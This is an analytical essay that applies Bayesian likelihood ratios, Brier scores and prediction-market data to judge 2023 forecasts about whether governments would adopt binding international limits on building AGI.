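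Soares is closest to the third observer. He said that before 2023 he had allowed for governments paying no attention, going as far as a Uranium Committee and no further, or racing. If so, the summits were not a great surprise, and he was right to change his mind only a little. Outsiders can't check what he privately expected, though, and MIRI has admitted that it did not foresee the level of interest, which suggests that at least some of his colleagues were surprised.

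A numerical example also supports the OpenAI commenter's broader point. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the pessimists have a good method of forecasting politics, and that a good method gets 90% of such forecasts right while a poor one gets 50%. The observer should then give any one forecast a 70% chance of being right. If the forecast about attention fails, the observer should lower the chance that the method is good from 50% to 17%, and the chance that the next forecast is right from 70% to 57%.

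If the forecast about attention was wrong, people should therefore be somewhat less confident in the forecast about binding limits too. How much less depends on whether both forecasts came from the same reasoning. Soares based his case about limits on the failure to ban gain-of-function research and on the size of the economic interests behind AI, and the summits did not refute either point.

### The limits claim

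Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that binding limits will come in time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the early summits were 80% likely if limits were coming and 50% likely if they were not, the ratio is 1.6. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives 1.6 to 9, or a 15% chance. Now suppose that what happened at the Paris summit in February 2025 was 30% likely if limits were coming and 60% likely if they were not, a ratio of 0.5. The odds fall to 0.8 to 9, or an 8.2% chance. The order of the two updates doesn't change the result.

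Both ratios are probably too far from 1. Shallow first agreements fit either view of the future, and the American refusal to sign in Paris had a lot to do with wording that limited nobody. Ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 seem more realistic:

| Chance of limits at the start | Summits 1.6, Paris 0.5 | Summits 1.1, Paris 0.9 | Summits 1.0, Paris 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
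| 30% | 26% | 30% | 18% |

The starting estimate affects the result far more than the events do. Someone who starts at 30% and takes the most pessimistic view of Paris in the table still ends up more hopeful than someone who starts at 10% and takes the most optimistic one. People who disagree about what Paris meant may do so because they held different beliefs in 2022, and the summits can't resolve that difference.

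### Three years without a limit

In November 2026, three years after Bletchley, there was still no binding limit on building AGI. This slightly favours the pessimists. Suppose that at the time of Bletchley an optimist gave a 30% chance of a limit within ten years and a pessimist gave 3%, each assuming the same chance every year.

The optimist's 30% is about 3.5% a year, so three years without a limit were 90% likely on that view. The pessimist's 3% is about 0.3% a year, which makes three such years 99% likely. The ratio of 90% to 99% is 0.91, which lowers the 8.2% from the last example to about 7.5%.

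Even ten years without governments agreeing on a limit would give a ratio of only 0.72. An agreement within the first three years would have favoured the optimist by a factor of 11.

If the deadline is fixed, the 7.5% figure fails to account for the shorter time left. It uses the ratio of 0.91, which compares two views of politics that both allow for a limit that never comes. An optimist who has learned nothing new about politics should still go from 30% to 22%, because only seven of the ten years remain. The same reasoning lowers 8.2% to 5.8%. For the limits claim, this adjustment is better than the ratio, unless AGI now looks further away than it did in 2023.

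A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. For the three years after Bletchley the optimist had given a limit about a 10.1% chance and the pessimist about 0.9%:

| | Optimist's Brier score | Pessimist's Brier score |
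|---|---|---|
| No limit in three years (what happened) | 0.0103 | 0.0001 |
| A limit within three years | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The pessimist did better, but only by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It usually takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and the pessimists of 2021 and 2022 made hardly any numerical forecasts.

In the 2023 conversation, Habryka gave a 35% chance that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk would say within two years that they wanted to be shut down along with everyone else. They had not done so by November 2025, so his Brier score on that question is 0.12. Soares expected them to answer "but china", and thought at least one lab leader would disappoint Habryka. That was a good prediction. In September 2026, Amodei published his plan to slow down and said American companies could do so only by as much as they lead China. But Soares gave no probability,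 so his prediction can't be scored.

### Several events from one cause

Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each friendly summit would overcount the evidence. Three summits would then raise a 10% chance to 31%. But the participants at Bletchley had already agreed to meet again in South Korea and France, so the Seoul summit was close to certain whether or not limits were coming. The only new evidence from Seoul was what governments agreed there.

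Pessimists can make the same mistake with bad news. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, took "safety" out of its institute's name and told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI. If an observer gives each of these a likelihood ratio of 0.5, a 10% chance of limits falls to 1.4%. But one election largely explains all three, so after seeing the first, the observer should have expected the other two and given them ratios close to 1.

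A forecaster should estimate how likely each new event was under each hypothesis, given everything that had already happened. This is hard, and people tend to skip it because separate headlines feel like separate facts. A simple safeguard is to list the causes first, such as a change of government or an AI accident, and give each cause, rather than each event, one likelihood ratio. The lapse of the Seoul thresholds would get its own ratio because it does not depend on the American election.

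### What forecasters expect

Some people have put numbers on questions close to the limits claim. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, one question asks whether both the United States and China will be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% for 2030 in July 2025. The forecast had hardly changed since October 2024, when Metaculus showed 20%. A similar question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks only whether both countries will sign one:

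| | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Treaty signed, January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |

The forecast probability that the two countries will sign a treaty is nearly double the probability that a treaty will bind them both. Forecasters have some reason to treat the two differently, because the United States has signed treaties that the Senate never approved. Together, the forecasts suggest that a signed treaty would bind both countries only about half the time. But only 19 people had answered the question about signing, and they may have been more optimistic than those who answered the other question.

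Neither question is quite about a binding limit. A treaty that made companies report their large training runs would monitor AI development but still leave everyone free to build AGI. So on these forecasters' view, the chance of a binding limit by 2030 must be lower than 19%. These forecasts also predate the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026.

Metaculus gave the treaty about a 1% chance of arriving before 2025, and resolved that part of the question as "no". The forecast's Brier score is 0.0001, which is the same as the pessimist's in the example above and about as uninformative.

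The chance of a treaty before AGI depends heavily on when AGI arrives. MIRI's staff poll in late 2023 put the median at about 2032, and the Metaculus forecast for being party to a treaty implies roughly a 25% chance by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047, assuming that AGI comes this century. With those dates, the chance of a treaty before AGI would be above 40%. Two people who agree about diplomacy could therefore differ by that much on the limits claim because they expect AGI at different times.

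The same panel thinks it much more likely that a government will act alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's power to order models off its market, and to Anthropic's own decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

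The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count because both models had already been released. The institute said it would monitor whether government action on GPT-5.6 met its rule. A forecaster could reasonably argue that it did or did not, since OpenAI was nominally free to refuse the request to limit that launch.

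Foreign policy specialists are pessimistic about joint AI rules. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. More than 80% scored it below 50, and the median was 29. The largest group thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement among many countries.

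A score of 29 describes how coherent someone expects governance to be, not a 29% probability. A person could give that score while being certain that no binding limit will come. The sample is also narrow. The think tank recruited mainly among its own members, 84% of those who gave their location were in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Brandt and Segal say the sample doesn't represent any wider population.

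The shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, reports that more than 70% called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results show only that more than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent if one happened, and that they thought the same of a binding treaty. The results don't show which is more likely to happen.

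### Changing the rule afterwards

Because the original forecasts were vague, both sides can adjust them to fit events. Soares said in 2023 that he would be "a little but not terribly surprised" if governments began to take AI seriously by his standards within three years. He was honest enough to add that, whatever level of seriousness governments reached, he might still see several levels above it. Three years have now passed, and only Soares can say whether his forecast came true.

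He hinted at what he meant by suggesting that serious people would ask what could justify building a larger model, rather than what might justify a pause. That is a usable test because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. No government had adopted such a rule for frontier AI by December 2026. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November come close, but they remain a proposal.

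Optimistic forecasts have the same problem. Habryka thought the plans of 2023 might lead labs to do things "quite differently" in two or three years. By late 2026, some labs had to publish safety frameworks by law, and Anthropic had let outside evaluators watch its training. Whether that counts as "quite differently" depends on whether one was hoping for changes like these or for smaller training runs.

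A forecast's score can depend heavily on its deadline. In the play-money prediction market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, traders at one point gave a 4% chance that this would happen for safety reasons before 2026. A pause of any length would have counted. None of the three announced one in time, so the traders did well. Nine months after the deadline, OpenAI paused for 11 days, which would very likely have counted if it had come in time. The later pause shouldn't lower the traders' score, but the 4% would have misled anyone who used it as a general measure of whether labs ever stop.

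In June, the Forecasting Research Institute rightly kept to the rule it had written for its own question, even though the rule excluded the most striking American action against an AI model up to that point. If a question turns out to miss something important, it is better to write a second question for the future than to change the first.

### Partial credit

Without a rule fixed in advance, a very small amount of credit for soft cooperation can decide who wins, though giving it some credit seems reasonable. The optimist in the earlier example gave a limit a 10.1% chance within three years, and the pessimist gave it 0.9%. The Brier score favors whoever is closer to the outcome, and the midpoint between their forecasts is 5.5%. If a judge counts three years of summits, institutes and promises as even 6% of a binding limit, the optimist wins. If the judge counts them as half a limit, the optimist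 scores 0.16 and the pessimist 0.24, where lower is better. That looks like a clear defeat for the pessimist, although no developer has had to stop.

It is better to ask several questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. A set for the years up to the end of 2028 might look like this:

| Question | What it tests | What would count as "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do the United States and China both accept a binding limit on building AGI? | Limits claim | The limit is in force in both countries, has consequences for a breach and rules out something a developer had planned |
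| Does a leading developer put off a training run because a rival does the same? | Coordination pessimism in general | A delay of at least six months, with the training run named and outsiders able to confirm it |
| Does a government speed up its own AGI project because it fears AGI? | Racing claim | An official text gives the danger as a reason for the project |
| If leading developers stop under a deal, does an outsider catch up within two years? | Containment claim | Independent tests find an equally capable model; ask this only if a deal exists |

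With these questions, a monitored pause between two labs would count fully against the general view but not at all against the limits claim. People could still argue over whether a rival caused a delay, but they would at least be arguing about evidence rather than how much a declaration is worth.

### Pessimism that fulfils itself

The AI researcher Andrew Critch raised a different difficulty with scoring these forecasts when he reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky responded by advising anyone who would rather coordinate to contact whichever developer was ahead.

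Whether Critch is right depends partly on which game the developers are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a gloomy forecast changes nothing because both labs build regardless. In the middle range of Grace's model, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With her payoffs and a 50% chance of doom, a player should hold off only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. If both players believe a forecast that puts the chance of the other holding off at 70%, both will build, and the forecast will have helped cause a race that each would have preferred to avoid.

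Pessimism about whether a rival will hold off does less harm when the danger is greater. With an 80% chance of doom, a player should hold off even if it thinks the rival has only a 12.5% chance of doing the same, because building is nearly as bad as losing. A pessimistic forecast therefore does the most damage when leaders think the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

Something similar can happen to campaigns for a treaty. Suppose that a treaty has a 15% chance if many people work for it and a 2% chance if few do, and that people join only if they think the chance is above 5%. A forecast of either 2% or 15% would be accurate if people believed it, because the first would keep them away and the second would bring them in. Over many such cases, both forecasters would look well calibrated, and no score could show that the lower forecasts had reduced the chance of success from 15% to 2%.

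Forecasters can deal with this by giving two numbers, one assuming people make a serious effort and one assuming they don't. The first is more useful for deciding what to do but harder to score, because only one of the two situations will occur.

Critch's point has limits. A few researchers in Berkeley probably had little influence on what presidents expected of one another, and pessimists sometimes act anyway. MIRI started its campaign for an international halt while calling success very unlikely. Soares also told Habryka that people had already tried. A group with similar backgrounds and good reasons to cooperate had met in Puerto Rico in 2015, he said, and it had not worked. That was a single attempt, made when AGI looked much further away, so it is weak evidence about what a serious effort would achieve now.
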